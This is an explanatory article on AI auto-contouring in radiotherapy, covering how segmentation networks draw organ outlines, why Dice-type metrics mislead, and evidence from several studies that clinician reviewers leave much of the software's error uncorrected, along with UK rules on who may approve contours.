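# Checking AI Contours in Radiotherapy: Reviewer Over-Trust and the Limits of Training

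## What contouring is and who now checks the software's work

Radiotherapy treats cancer with beams of radiation, shaped to give the tumour a high dose and the organs around it as little as possible. About half of all people with cancer receive it at some point in their illness, according to *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (Buchner, Osuala and colleagues, 2026). Before the first treatment, somebody has to outline the tumour region and the healthy organs on each slice of the patient's scan. These outlines, called contours, stack up into three-dimensional shapes. For most of the field's history, people drew them by hand. Software now produces a first version, called an auto-contour, within minutes, and a member of staff (the reviewer) checks it, edits it where necessary and approves it.

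### From scan to dose plan

At a planning appointment, the patient has a CT scan while lying in the treatment position. Staff or software then contour the organs, a reviewer checks the contours, a planner works out the beams, and an oncologist signs off the plan. Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues (2026) found in *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* that the median wait from scan to first treatment in English hospitals was 15 to 17 days. The later steps all depend on the contours, because the planning software calculates dose for whatever lies inside each outline, whether or not the outline follows the organ.

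Suppose a man has cancer confined to the prostate. His bladder sits above it, his rectum directly behind it, and the heads of his thigh bones to either side. These are organs at risk (OARs), healthy organs near the tumour whose dose the plan must limit. The clinical target volume (CTV) is the visible tumour plus the tissue thought likely to hold microscopic disease. Here it is the whole prostate and perhaps the base of the seminal vesicles, two small glands attached to it. The planning target volume (PTV) adds a margin around the CTV, say 5 mm, because the prostate shifts as the bladder fills and gas moves through the rectum, and because nobody lies in exactly the same position twice. At the back, the PTV overlaps the front wall of the rectum, which causes much of the difficulty in planning.

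Contouring OARs and CTVs requires different kinds of knowledge. The rectum is visible on the scan, and clinicians can trace its border largely from image contrast. As Buchner and colleagues explain, clinicians infer the invisible edge of a CTV from tumour biology, lymphatic drainage routes, disease stage and any earlier surgery, and they disagree about it much more than about organs.

Suppose the contour of the rectum leaves out a strip of the front wall. The planning software will not limit the dose to that strip, and the dose report, which counts only tissue inside the contour, will show the rectum within its limits. The man may have rectal bleeding months later. Drawing the rectum too large also does harm, though less obviously. If the excess lies towards the prostate, the planner has to reduce the dose to tissue that didn't need protection, and the tumour may get less than it should.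 If the excess lies well above or below the beams, it adds volume that receives hardly any radiation, which makes any limit expressed as a percentage of the organ easier to meet. A contour in the wrong place has both faults, because it protects tissue outside the organ and leaves part of the organ unprotected.

The same holds for the target. A CTV that is too small leaves cancer cells outside the high dose. One that is too large irradiates more normal tissue and raises the risk of side effects, according to *Radiotherapy target volume definition and peer review* (2022) from the Royal College of Radiologists, the professional body for clinical oncologists in the UK. Either error recurs at every session because all sessions follow the same plan. Margins used to absorb some of the error, but the College's *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) notes that daily imaging has allowed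 departments to shrink them. How much an error matters depends on where it lies. A three-millimetre error can change the plan where the dose falls off steeply but may change nothing at the far end of the organ.

### How the software draws

A CT scan is a block of small cells, or voxels, each holding a number for how strongly the tissue there absorbs X-rays. To build an auto-contouring tool, developers collect many scans in which people have labeled each voxel as part of an organ or as background. They then train a neural network by adjusting its internal weights until its labels match the human ones as closely as possible. For each voxel in a new scan, the network scores every possible label, and the tool keeps the one with the best score. An organ's contour is the border of the region with that organ's label.

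Most clinical tools are based on a network design called U-Net. The first half of the network shrinks the scan in steps, which loses detail but lets the network combine information from a wide area. The second half restores the full resolution, using fine detail passed through direct links from the first half.

This procedure partly explains why the mistakes look as they do. Neighbouring voxels have nearly the same surroundings, so their scores change gradually and the border tends to be smooth. The weights also reflect the usual shape of each organ, so where the image of a bladder is ambiguous, the output shifts towards a typical bladder shape, even if this patient's is different. The finished line looks equally definite everywhere, even where two labels had nearly equal scores. The Royal College of Radiologists warns that smooth edges and an appropriate shape make some errors hard to detect.

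Products now outline far more than the handful of organs in the prostate example. TotalSegmentator, a widely known research tool that Buchner and colleagues describe, labels 104 structures on CT. Hall (2026) reported on 28 November, in *FDA Clears Automated CT Contouring Software for Radiation Therapy Planning*, that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared PV-iCurve Pro, which outlines more than 200. Few reviewers of any profession have drawn that many by hand. The structures include lymph node regions from the head to the pelvis, which are commonly part of a CTV and whose borders follow convention and clinical reasoning more than anything visible on the scan.

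### Measuring the distance between two contours

Studies of auto-contouring compare the software's outline with a reference outline, usually an expert's, and commonly use four measures. Dice is twice the overlap of the two shapes divided by the sum of their sizes, and ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). Surface Dice (sDSC) is the share of the two contours' surfaces that lies within a set tolerance of each other, also from 0 to 1. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any point on either contour to the nearest point on the other. Many studies instead use the 95th percentile of these distances, so that a few stray points do not determine the result. The mean distance to agreement (MDA) is the average of the same distances, in millimetres.

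A simplified rectum shows how Dice and surface Dice differ. In side view, the reference contour is a rectangle 20 mm wide and 50 mm long, with an area of 1,000 mm². Contour A is correct except that it stops 5 mm short at one end. Contour B lies 0.73 mm inside the reference all the way round. Both enclose 900 mm², all of it inside the reference, so both have a Dice of 2 × 900 ÷ (1,000 + 900), or 0.95. Contour A and the reference have 270 mm of outline between them, of which 228 mm lie within 2 mm of the other outline. With a 2 mm tolerance, contour A's surface Dice is therefore 228 ÷ 270, or 0.84.

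| Measure | Contour A: 5 mm short at one end | Contour B: 0.73 mm too tight all round |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mean distance to agreement | 0.7 mm | 0.7 mm |
| Surface Dice, 2 mm tolerance | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Hausdorff distance | 5 mm | 1 mm |

Hardly any clinician would edit contour B. Contour A could spoil a plan if the missing end lies beside the target, yet Dice and MDA do not distinguish the two. None of the four measures accounts for dose, and all are calculated as if one person's drawing were correct. For these reasons, the Royal College of Radiologists says geometric measures have "very limited clinical relevance" and notes that the field has no agreed thresholds for an acceptable contour. A high Dice score in a study is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer caught the errors that mattered.

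### What each profession learns

Clinical oncologists are doctors who, in the UK, spend at least two years in internal medicine after their foundation posts and then about five in the specialty. The Royal College of Radiologists, in its *Clinical Oncology Specialty Training Curriculum* (2026), requires them to interpret scans correctly for both targets and OARs, and to understand the limitations of automated segmentation. Deciding what belongs in a CTV is mainly their job. Their knowledge also has limits. A consultant concentrates on one or two cancer types, and Brothwell (2024) notes the College's advice that trainees should review complex or uncertain imaging with a radiologist.

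Therapeutic radiographers deliver the treatment, and in some centres they also contour. *The standards of proficiency for radiographers*, in force since September 2023, sets out what their UK regulator, the Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC), requires them to know when they qualify. They must understand the cross-sectional anatomy of the head, neck, limbs, chest, abdomen and pelvis, identify OARs on images, and generate a treatment plan. They must also be aware of the principles of AI and recognise the limits of their own practice. Tracing an organ's border on every slice according to a protocol takes more skill than identifying the organ, and noticing that someone else's border is 4 mm out takes more still. Radiographers who contour learn these skills after qualifying. A UK occupational standard, *Outline anatomical structure to agreed protocols*, covers outlining OARs and prescribed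 anatomical parts of the CTV.

Dosimetrists prepare the treatment plan and often contour the OARs. They commonly come from radiography or technical posts in medical physics, and they learn much of their anatomy by working on the cancers their department treats most. Medical physicists use some anatomy, but they mainly learn how radiation deposits dose, how to calibrate the machines and how to verify plans. They usually lead the testing of new software. National rules and local protocols determine which of these people may approve a contour.

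The College also requires all of them to have separate training in reviewing auto-contours, because reviewing a contour is a different skill from drawing one. Learning to draw the bladder well doesn't teach a radiographer where a particular product makes errors on bladders.

### Who reviews now: the King's College London evaluation

NHS England commissioned researchers at King's College London to study what auto-contouring changed in ordinary departments. Both parts of the work covered only organs at risk (OARs). Inverarity and colleagues gathered records of 626 patients from eight NHS departments, 399 with software contours and 227 with manual ones. *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* (Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 32 staff in five English cancer centres: 15 radiographers and dosimetrists, nine clinical scientists and eight oncologists.

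Clinical oncologists reviewed 100% of the manually contoured cases but only 39% of the AI-assisted ones, according to the conference abstract *Evaluating the Impact of Implementing AI-Assisted Contouring on Radiotherapy Staff and Workflows* by Inverarity, Baeza and colleagues (2025). The full paper gives the figure for AI-assisted cases as 38%. Dosimetrists were the first to review 43% of the software's contour sets, therapeutic radiographers 14%, physicists 3% and advanced clinical practitioners 2%.

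No department adopted the software during the study, and two of the eight supplied only manual cases, so these figures don't compare the same departments before and after a purchase. The 38% figure covers only first reviewers. Some departments add a second review, so oncologists may have seen the rest then. Baeza and colleagues describe the oncologist as still responsible for approving every contour and the plan.

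The researchers interpreted the shift as freeing staff time. One clinical scientist estimated that drawing organs by hand took between half an hour and two hours per patient, while the software took five or ten minutes. Interviewees said they now spent more time on planning, contouring the tumour and improving the service. One oncologist said, "I don't think our expertise is drawing around lumps and bumps!" Oncologists are in short supply, so it makes sense to keep them for the CTV, where their judgement matters most. A dosimetrist who contours organs every day may well know the organs' borders better than a busy consultant. But the total time from scan to treatment was much the same in both pathways. Contour review took a median of three days from start to finish in the AI pathway and one day in the manual pathway, partly because departments booked review sessions at fixed intervals.

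The other reading is that the check now involves less expertise. In the manual cases, oncologists drew 86% of the contours and reviewed all of them, so a specialist had usually looked at each organ twice. With the software, no person drew the contours, and 62% of contour sets passed their first review without an oncologist. Baeza and colleagues report from the interviews that radiographers, dosimetrists and scientists left accountability to the oncologists who would look at the contours later. This is worrying because, if the oncologists in turn rely on the earlier review, nobody has done the full check.

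Many of the staff affected worry that AI will weaken skills. In *Contouring in transition* (2025), a survey of 163 radiation oncologists and physicists in German-speaking countries, nearly half feared that trainees would understand sectional anatomy less well. In the survey behind *R-AI-diographers* (2025), a UK radiographer predicted that colleagues would depend on AI "without the knowledge or skills to realise when something is incorrect". These responses are predictions and don't show that skills have declined.

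The King's data don't really settle which of the two readings is right. Reviewers scored 15.9% of the software's contour sets as needing no edits, 64.4% as needing minor edits, 16.2% moderate edits and 3.5% major edits. But the reviewer who gives the score may also have missed an error, and a contour with a missed error is recorded as acceptable. The second reviews are more suggestive. Second reviewers scored 184 sets and asked for moderate or major edits in 13%, which is a substantial share if a colleague had already corrected those contours. The software does free up time, then, while a loss of expertise is possible but unmeasured. Any such loss is also likely to vary by structure, since no breast case needed more than minor edits, while prostate and head and neck cases needed the most.

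The staff knew that the tool made mistakes. One oncologist estimated that about 75% of contours needed no changes, 25% needed a tweak, and perhaps 2% were so wrong that it was better to start again. A radiographer whose department treats some patients face down said that the software then swapped left and right and placed the head of the thigh bone outside the body "on a little square". Another oncologist said that after an operation "things get in a muddle". Interviewees rightly took such errors as proof that the software needs a human supervisor, but anyone would notice a thigh bone outside the body. Reviewers who regularly see absurd mistakes may even come to believe that they catch everything, while missing a plausible rectum contour that lacks a strip. Clinicians also told Baeza and colleagues that they reviewed a software contour exactly as they would a colleague's, although the Royal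 College of Radiologists cautions that the two go wrong in different ways.

### Why a reviewer approves a wrong contour

If the reviewer approved the contour that leaves out a strip of the man's rectal wall, the approval would look the same in the record under any of three different explanations.

The reviewer may not know the anatomy. Someone who has never learned where the rectum ends and the sigmoid colon begins has nothing to compare the outline with, and will accept a neat one in roughly the right place. The remedy is to teach the reviewer that structure or give it to another reviewer. A warning about trusting software is useless, because a reviewer who becomes suspicious without knowing the anatomy can only hesitate or edit at random.

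Another reviewer knows the anatomy but defers to the software. Two biases contribute to this, both defined by the College. Automation bias is the tendency to favour the system's output despite evidence or knowledge that it is wrong, and it leads the reviewer to leave a doubtful border alone. Anchoring is the undue influence of the first interpretation a person sees. It affects even a reviewer who edits the border, who may move it 2 mm when it needed to move 5 mm. Anatomy lessons do little for either bias, since the reviewer already knows the anatomy. Changing the conditions of the judgement may help, for instance by having reviewers decide where a critical border runs before they see the software's version, or by showing them cases in which their own tool failed.

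The clearest experiment on deference comes from mammography. As *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) recounts, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings said to come from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and, less steeply, from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The size of the effect may not carry over to contouring in a clinic, because the task is different and the experiment's error rate was far higher than a clinic would tolerate. In radiotherapy for bladder cancer, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues concluded in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* that the accuracy of a physician-reviewed contour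 depended strongly on how accurate the software's original was.

The reviewer may also have missed the error by never looking at it. If the strip is missing on six slices, the reviewer may have scrolled past them, or checked the cross-sections without opening the side view. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes the general pattern, in which operators treat automated output as a substitute for their own search. Neither knowledge nor scepticism helps a reviewer who has not opened the slice. Protected time helps, as does a fixed order for checking structures and planes, with some record of what the reviewer viewed.

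A department can tell these cases apart with modest effort by giving the reviewer the same scan without any outline and asking them to draw the rectum. If the drawing is wrong in the same place, the reviewer lacks the knowledge to draw it correctly. If it is right, the reviewer either deferred to the software or did not look, and the department can usually tell which from a log of the slices opened during the original review.

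The causes also reinforce one another. A reviewer who is unsure of the anatomy has a sensible reason to defer to software that is nearly right four times out of five. A long run of good contours makes checking feel pointless, even to an expert. Over-trust, meaning more reliance on an auto-contour than its reliability in the case at hand justifies, can arise in any of these ways. If reviewers have only ten minutes per patient, an anatomy course will improve their knowledge, but they still won't have time to open the slices.

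## How much of a wrong contour reviewers correct

A reviewer who notices that a contour is wrong may still correct too little of it. The most direct measurement of how much error remains after review comes from University Hospital Essen in Germany, where Guberina and colleagues had 13 physicians correct target contours for bladder cancer. Their results, from April 2026, quantify the shortfall but do not explain it.

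### The Essen bladder study

The hospital treats some bladder cancers with online adaptive radiotherapy. Staff scan the patient at the start of a session, redo the contours and the plan while the patient lies on the couch, and then scan again to check for movement, which is common because the bladder keeps filling. Software propagates the CTV from one scan to the next by stretching the first image to fit the second and moving the contour with it.

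Guberina and colleagues propagated the approved CTV from the first scan of a session to the second in three ways. One algorithm stretched the CTV to follow changes in the bladder and rectum contours. Another also used image brightness. The third method copied the CTV across without changing its shape. The researchers screened 213 treatment sessions for patches of the CTV's surface where the two stretching algorithms placed the border more than 5 mm apart, and chose 13 patches from ten sessions.

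Each patch lay near a landmark, such as the edge of the pubic bone or a calcification in the prostate. The researchers lined up the two scans at the landmark to work out where the border belonged on the second scan, without relying on anyone's drawing of it. This is an unusual strength, since most contouring studies have only another person's opinion as their reference.

Each physician corrected all ten cases three times within three months, starting from a different method's contour each time. The order was random, and the physicians didn't know which method had produced each contour. They could see the first scan and its approved contour next to the second scan, and had up to 100 minutes for ten cases.

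For every patch, the researchers compared two of the physician's corrected contours, one that began with the better stretching algorithm and one that began with the worse. If review had removed the errors, the contour that started worse would have ended worse only about half the time, by chance. It ended worse in 151 of 169 comparisons, or 89%. The physicians noticed some of the error, since they made the larger correction to the worse contour in 119 of the 169 pairs. Their corrections were usually in proportion to the error but too small.

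Across all three methods, an average of 70% of the original error remained after correction, so a border that began 10 mm off would end about 7 mm off. The best physician left 43% of the error and the worst left 103%, which is effectively all of it given the estimate's uncertainty.

Experience explained only a little of this variation. Physicians with two to four years of contouring experience left about 13 percentage points less of the error uncorrected than those with six months to two years, and physicians with more than four years left about 12 points less. Experience beyond the second year made no visible difference. Seniority alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing reviewers.

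The starting contour also influenced the CTV's surface outside the 13 difficult patches, where the two stretching algorithms typically differed by only 1.8 mm. About 75% of that difference remained after the same physician had edited both versions. This finding doesn't depend on the researchers' reference border. The remaining difference may be harmless, since few clinicians would bother to correct 1.8 mm.

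To see whether the leftover errors mattered, the researchers calculated the dose to the target tissue outside the contour. They expressed it as an equivalent uniform dose, the dose that would have the same effect on the tumour if spread evenly. This measure gives heavy weight to cold spots. Before any review, with a PTV margin of 3 mm, the dose was below 95% in 38% of the patches. The researchers then combined the corrected contours of all 13 physicians into one.

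| PTV margin | Patches still below 95% after review |
|---|---|
| 3 mm | 23% |
| 5 mm | 15% |
| 7 mm | 8% |

There were only 13 patches, so these percentages correspond to three, two and one of them. The volumes were also small, typically 1.4% of the CTV. Errors partly average out over a course of treatment if they fall in a different place at each session, but not if they recur in the same place, as could well happen when the bladder always fills between the two scans. Online adaptation is appealing largely because it allows smaller margins, but Guberina and colleagues conclude that the margin should include an extra allowance for the error that remains after review, which offsets part of that reduction.

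### What the Essen study leaves open

The 70% figure applies to difficult places in one hospital's patients. The researchers looked for patches where the algorithms disagreed, so the study doesn't show how often such errors occur. The errors also came from propagating a target between two scans of the same person. A neural network that outlines a rectum on a planning CT makes different mistakes, and its reviewer has no approved contour of the same rectum for comparison. All the reviewers were physicians, so the results give no direct figure for radiographers or dosimetrists.

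The larger limitation is that nobody drew the border from scratch. A physician who reduces a 10 mm error to 7 mm may be deferring to the software, or may be unable to see the border clearly on that scan and would have been just as far off without a starting contour. The random order of the starting contours is good evidence that the software influenced what the physicians drew, but it can't distinguish between these two causes.

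Reviewers may well have left errors in place because they couldn't see the correct edge. When only part of the bladder is the target, the CTV's border can run through the bladder wall or nearby tissue without following any visible boundary. Guberina and colleagues describe the effect as automation bias, but their design supports only the more modest claim that much of the software's error remains after review, for whatever reason.

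### Why leaning on the software can be reasonable

A simple model helps to explain how a sensible reviewer could end up leaving most of an error in place. It is only an illustration, and its figures are invented. Suppose the reviewer forms an estimate of where a border runs and then places the final contour somewhere between that estimate and the software's line:

final contour = *w* × software + (1 − *w*) × own estimate

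The weight *w* runs from 0 for a reviewer who ignores the software to 1 for a reviewer who accepts its line unchanged. If the two sources err independently, and neither leans consistently in one direction, the weight that gives the smallest average squared error is

best *w* = own variance ÷ (own variance + software variance)

where the variance is the square of the typical error. Suppose the software's typical error is 2 mm. A reviewer who would be 4 mm out alone should give the software a weight of 16 ÷ (16 + 4), or 0.8. A reviewer who would be only 2 mm out should give it 4 ÷ (4 + 4), or 0.5.

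| | Reviewer with 4 mm own error | Reviewer with 2 mm own error |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight on the software | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Typical final error, ordinary case | 1.8 mm | 1.4 mm |
| Average error left after a 10 mm software failure | 8 mm | 5 mm |

In ordinary cases, both reviewers improve on the software and on their own unaided drawing. The weaker reviewer gains more from deferring to the software, because ignoring it would raise that reviewer's typical error from 1.8 mm to 4 mm. Telling this reviewer to be more sceptical would make most patients' contours worse.

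The same habit works badly when the software makes a large error. If the software misplaces a border by 10 mm, the weaker reviewer, who gives its contour a weight of 0.8, leaves 8 mm of the error, and even the better reviewer leaves 5 mm. Such errors can be too rare to change the habit. If one occurred in every hundred contours, the best fixed weight for the weaker reviewer would fall only from 0.80 to 0.76. Contours would still be good on average, but one patient in a hundred would receive a plan based on a badly misplaced border.

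A careful reviewer would not use a fixed weight, because a large gap between the software's line and their own estimate is a reason to look again. How much the gap reveals depends on how well the reviewer knows the anatomy. If the errors follow a bell curve, the better reviewer will be 10 mm or more away from working software about once in 2,500 contours, so a gap that large almost certainly means that something has gone wrong. The weaker reviewer will be that far from working software about once in 40 contours. If the software fails once per hundred contours, only about one in six of the large gaps this reviewer sees would come from a real failure. The weaker reviewer would usually be right to conclude that the mistake was their own, and would therefore approve the failures too.

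Anatomical knowledge therefore reduces how much a reviewer needs to rely on the software and makes the software's failures easier to notice.

In the model, the average share of a software error that survives review equals *w*, the weight the reviewer gives the software. The Essen physicians thus behaved as if they gave it a weight of 0.7, which would be the best choice for a reviewer whose typical error is about 3 mm when the software's is 2 mm. They also seem to have given it much the same weight in the difficult patches as elsewhere, which suggests a general habit of settling between their own judgment and the software's contour. Whether the habit suited them depends on how well they could have drawn the border themselves, which the study didn't measure.

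### Oncologists who had also drawn the prostate by hand

*Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) included the missing comparison. Two radiation oncologists in Iran, each with more than ten years' experience, contoured the prostate and nearby organs by hand on CT scans. Two months later, they edited a commercial program's contours of the same patients without seeing their earlier drawings. A panel of a radiologist and two prostate oncologists agreed on a reference contour for each structure, and the comparison with these references covered 25 patients.

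The table compares each contour with the panel's, using Dice and the 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance.

| | Software alone | First oncologist: by hand / editing | Second oncologist: by hand / editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate, Dice | 0.74 | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.83 / 0.80 |
| Prostate, distance | 9.7 mm | 5.8 / 8.3 mm | 5.4 / 11.8 mm |
| Rectum, Dice | 0.75 | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.86 / 0.86 |
| Rectum, distance | 8.3 mm | 4.1 / 6.8 mm | 2.8 / 5.6 mm |
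| Bladder, Dice | 0.93 | 0.93 / 0.94 | 0.91 / 0.94 |

For the prostate, both oncologists were less accurate when they edited the software's contour than when they began with a blank scan. Their edits improved its Dice score, but closed only about two thirds of the gap between the software's contours and the ones they drew by hand. For the second oncologist, the worst parts of the border were further off after editing than before. The rectum mostly followed the same pattern, although the first oncologist's change in distance fell just short of statistical significance and the second's Dice score didn't change. The bladder, whose edge is easier to see, came out slightly better with the software, as did some measurements for the heads of the thigh bones.

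Ignorance of the anatomy can't explain the result for the prostate, because both oncologists had already drawn it better. Nor can sensible weighting. In the model, a reviewer who gives the software the best weight always improves on working alone, and does worse only by giving it more than twice that weight. For a reviewer with a typical error of 2 mm and software that is usually 4 mm out on the prostate, the best weight is 0.2, and any weight above 0.4 leaves the reviewer worse off than working alone. The model is simplified, since poor contrast at the edge of the prostate can cause a person and a program to make errors in the same direction, but the two oncologists still ended up closer to the software's weaker contour than they should have.

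Arjmandi and colleagues suggest that, rather than being biased, the oncologists may have decided that the contours were good enough and that a few millimetres would make no difference to the plan. The researchers propose interviewing clinicians after they contour to find out. For the patient, the reason matters less than whether the judgement was right, and the dose results are only partly reassuring about that.

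In one analysis, covering nine patients per oncologist, the researchers made a plan for the panel's contours and recalculated the dose to the other contours. Target coverage generally looked better with the edited contours than with the hand-drawn ones, even though the edited contours were less accurate. The software had drawn the middle of the prostate too small, the oncologists had barely changed it, and a smaller target is easier to cover. In another analysis, the researchers made a new plan for each set of contours, and every plan met the hospital's criteria. But they appear to have scored each plan on the contours used to make it. If so, meeting the criteria doesn't establish that the part of the prostate missing from the contour received its full dose.

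The study was small, with two oncologists and one product. The oncologists always edited the AI contours after drawing by hand, so any memory of the patients should have helped the edited contours. The order is therefore unlikely to explain the finding, but a study at a single hospital can't show how common the pattern is.

### When the software is usually right

Deferring to the software should do less damage when it is more accurate, and studies of routine use broadly support this. In *Human factors in the clinical implementation of deep learning-based automated contouring* (Abdulkadir, Luximon and colleagues, 2023), treatment planners edited contours from a neural network that their own hospital had trained to outline the bladder, rectum and heads of the thigh bones on MRI scans for pelvic radiotherapy. Their role is the closest to that of the dosimetrists in the King's College London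 evaluation.

In the first 30 patients after the network came into use, the planners left about 95% of slices through the thigh bones unchanged, along with 60% of those through the bladder and 68% of those through the rectum. The median Dice between their final contours and the network's was 0.98 for both the bladder and the rectum. In an earlier test, on patients whose contours staff had drawn without the network, it was 0.93 for the bladder and 0.87 for the rectum, so starting from the network's contours evidently made the planners' final ones more like them.

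To find out whether this mattered, three expert planners redrew from scratch the organs of 20 patients, half treated before the change and half after. Agreement between the clinical contours and the experts' rose from 0.91 to 0.93 for the thigh bones and hardly changed for the bladder. For the rectum it fell from 0.88 to 0.85, which wasn't statistically significant. The differences in maximum dose to the bladder and rectum didn't change significantly either. An experienced planner who reviewed the contours used for treatment found four slices, in two patients, with a low probability of meaningfully affecting the dose, and none with a higher probability. Abdulkadir and colleagues concluded that automation bias was present but did little harm.

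That is a fair reading for an accurate network and organs with fairly clear borders. The weighting model also predicts it, since a reviewer loses little by deferring to software that is nearly always right. But ten patients on each side of the comparison are too few to include many rare failures, and the slight fall for the rectum could be chance or a small real loss.

A larger and more recent comparison found a similar shift. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring*, examined the records of 150 patients with rectal cancer at a cancer centre in Beijing. Oncologists drew contours by hand before the hospital adopted its software. When the software was later run on those cases for the study, its OAR contours had an average Dice of 0.80 with the hand-drawn ones. Once oncologists were editing the software's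 contours, the average was 0.88. For the CTV, it rose only from 0.87 to 0.88. The CTV figure may have changed less because oncologists hold firmer views about targets than about the bowel or the bladder, or because they already agreed closely with the software on the CTV, which left less room for change.

After the hospital installed a better version in December 2024, agreement between software and final contours rose again, to 0.93 for the CTV and 0.95 for the OARs. This rise alone could reflect either better software or weaker review, so Wang and colleagues ran a separate test. Six oncologists contoured 21 cases, either by hand or with one of the two software versions, and no oncologist saw the same case twice. The newer version gave the most accurate CTVs. However, accuracy was measured against the contours the hospital had approved for treatment, and if some of those had begun as software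 output, the comparison would favour the software.

Averages can also hide the errors that matter. In *Comprehensive clinical evaluation of deep learning-based auto-segmentation for radiotherapy*, radiation oncologists contoured targets and organs for cervical cancer with and without software. With the software, their mean Dice against the original manual contours rose from 0.76 to 0.82, and their median time fell from 82 minutes to 51. The mean Hausdorff distance, which measures the error at a contour's worst point, hardly changed, going from 25.1 mm to 24.4 mm, although it varied less with the software.

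Not every study has detected a bias. Casati, Piffer and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool for male pelvis CT*, tested an atlas, an older kind of program that maps contours from previous patients onto a new scan. Four experienced oncologists judged whether contours of the bladder, rectum, pelvic lymph nodes and heads of the thigh bones in six patients were acceptable or needed correction. They reviewed contours they had drawn by hand and contours they had edited from the atlas, mixed with colleagues' work so that they couldn't tell which was which.

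The oncologists accepted both versions in 81 of the 96 pairs and rejected both in three. In the other 12, they accepted only the edited contour eight times and only the hand-drawn one four times, a difference that chance could easily produce. Only these 12 pairs can show a difference, and they would have had to split at least 10 to 2 to reach statistical significance. Casati and colleagues say that any bias was undetectable with a sample of this size. Each oncologist also judged their own work, and someone who overlooks an error in the rectum while editing may overlook it again when grading. The result is weak evidence that no bias exists, and it doesn't contradict the Essen study, which measured distance from an independent reference.

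### Time pressure and experience

Pathology offers a useful comparison because one experiment recorded each person's own estimate before showing them the software's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a program's suggestion. Half the images had a ten-second time limit.

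The suggestions improved accuracy overall, but in 38 of 560 assisted judgements, about 7%, a wrong suggestion led a participant to change an answer from the correct side of a clinical threshold to the wrong side. That rate understates the risk from a wrong suggestion, because the 560 include many judgements in which the software was right or the participant was already wrong. Time pressure raised the average error in these reversals from 19 to 28 percentage points, though the size of that increase is uncertain with only 38 cases. The reversals were equally frequent with and without time pressure, with 19 in each condition.

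In their final answers, participants gave their own estimate a weight of about 0.55 and the software's 0.44. Under time pressure, the software's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. A contour is much more complicated than a percentage, so these weights won't transfer directly to radiotherapy. But if hurried reviewers behave similarly, a busy clinic could send contours with larger errors to treatment than a quiet one, even if it approves no more wrong contours.

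More experienced participants relied on the software somewhat less. *BAT-RM* (2026), a study of auto-contours for cervical cancer, seems at first to suggest the opposite. Doctors with less than ten years' experience edited an average of 1.7 slices per case, compared with 0.9 for those with at least ten years and 0.4 for those with at least 20. The least experienced group made major edits in 14.3% of cases and the most experienced in 1.4%.

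The two findings are compatible because the software in the cervical study was accurate and left little to correct. A junior doctor who changes a good contour may be uncertain rather than vigilant, and an expert who leaves it alone may have checked it properly or hardly looked. The number of edits doesn't distinguish these cases, so a falling edit rate in routine use is also hard to interpret. Tests with planted errors can distinguish the cases because they give reviewers a contour that is known to be wrong.

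### Why agreement between reviewers proves little

Departments often judge auto-contouring partly by whether it makes their staff more consistent. Darby, Kilgour and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software*, reviewed 25 studies and found that people who edit auto-contours generally agree with one another more closely than people who draw by hand. The benefit was clearest for organs such as the lungs, bladder and heart, and limited where the anatomy is complex. Several studies gave the same people the same scans again after one week to a month, so memory may have made some of the contours more alike.

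Consistency matters because if one oncologist routinely draws the rectum 2 cm longer than another, the dose figures for their patients aren't comparable. But oncologists who edit the same starting contour tend to produce similar results even if that contour is wrong. In the prostate study, the Dice score between the two oncologists' prostate contours rose from 0.78 when they drew by hand to 0.89 when they edited the software's version. A department that measured only this agreement would have recorded an improvement, even though each oncologist's edited contours were further from the expert panel's than the ones they drew by hand.

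The same problem limits what a second reviewer can add. Combining several people's judgements normally cancels out individual mistakes, because one person errs inwards where another errs outwards, but it can't cancel a bias that shifts everyone in the same direction. When Guberina and colleagues pooled the corrected contours of all 13 Essen physicians, 62% of the software's original error remained, compared with an average of 70% for the physicians individually. That difference was well within chance.

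## Deciding who may approve which contours

Adding a second reviewer achieves little if both reviewers start from the same wrong contour, so the choice of each reviewer matters a lot. UK rules allow a hospital to let a dosimetrist approve rectum contours or a radiographer approve prostate contours. But neither the law nor professional guidance provides a test of whether that person is good enough, so the hospital has to devise its own.

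### What the rules require

In England, the basic condition is that a healthcare professional must review the contours. It is set by NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning* (2023) is an early value assessment, a provisional recommendation that let the NHS use nine products while more evidence was collected. NICE's announcement of the draft, *Artificial intelligence to speed up contouring in radiotherapy treatment planning*, described the reviewer as "a trained healthcare professional" who edits the contours as needed. The condition does not specify a profession or level of skill.

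The assessment that NICE commissioned beforehand supports some caution about which organs to delegate. Lovell, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence auto-contouring to aid radiotherapy treatment planning*, found that most auto-contours were usable with minor edits or none, but that small organs were consistently harder to auto-contour. Most of the studies covered the head and neck or the male pelvis. The assessment excluded adaptive radiotherapy because experts advised that it follows a different care pathway, yet most of the direct evidence on radiographers' contouring comes from adaptive radiotherapy.

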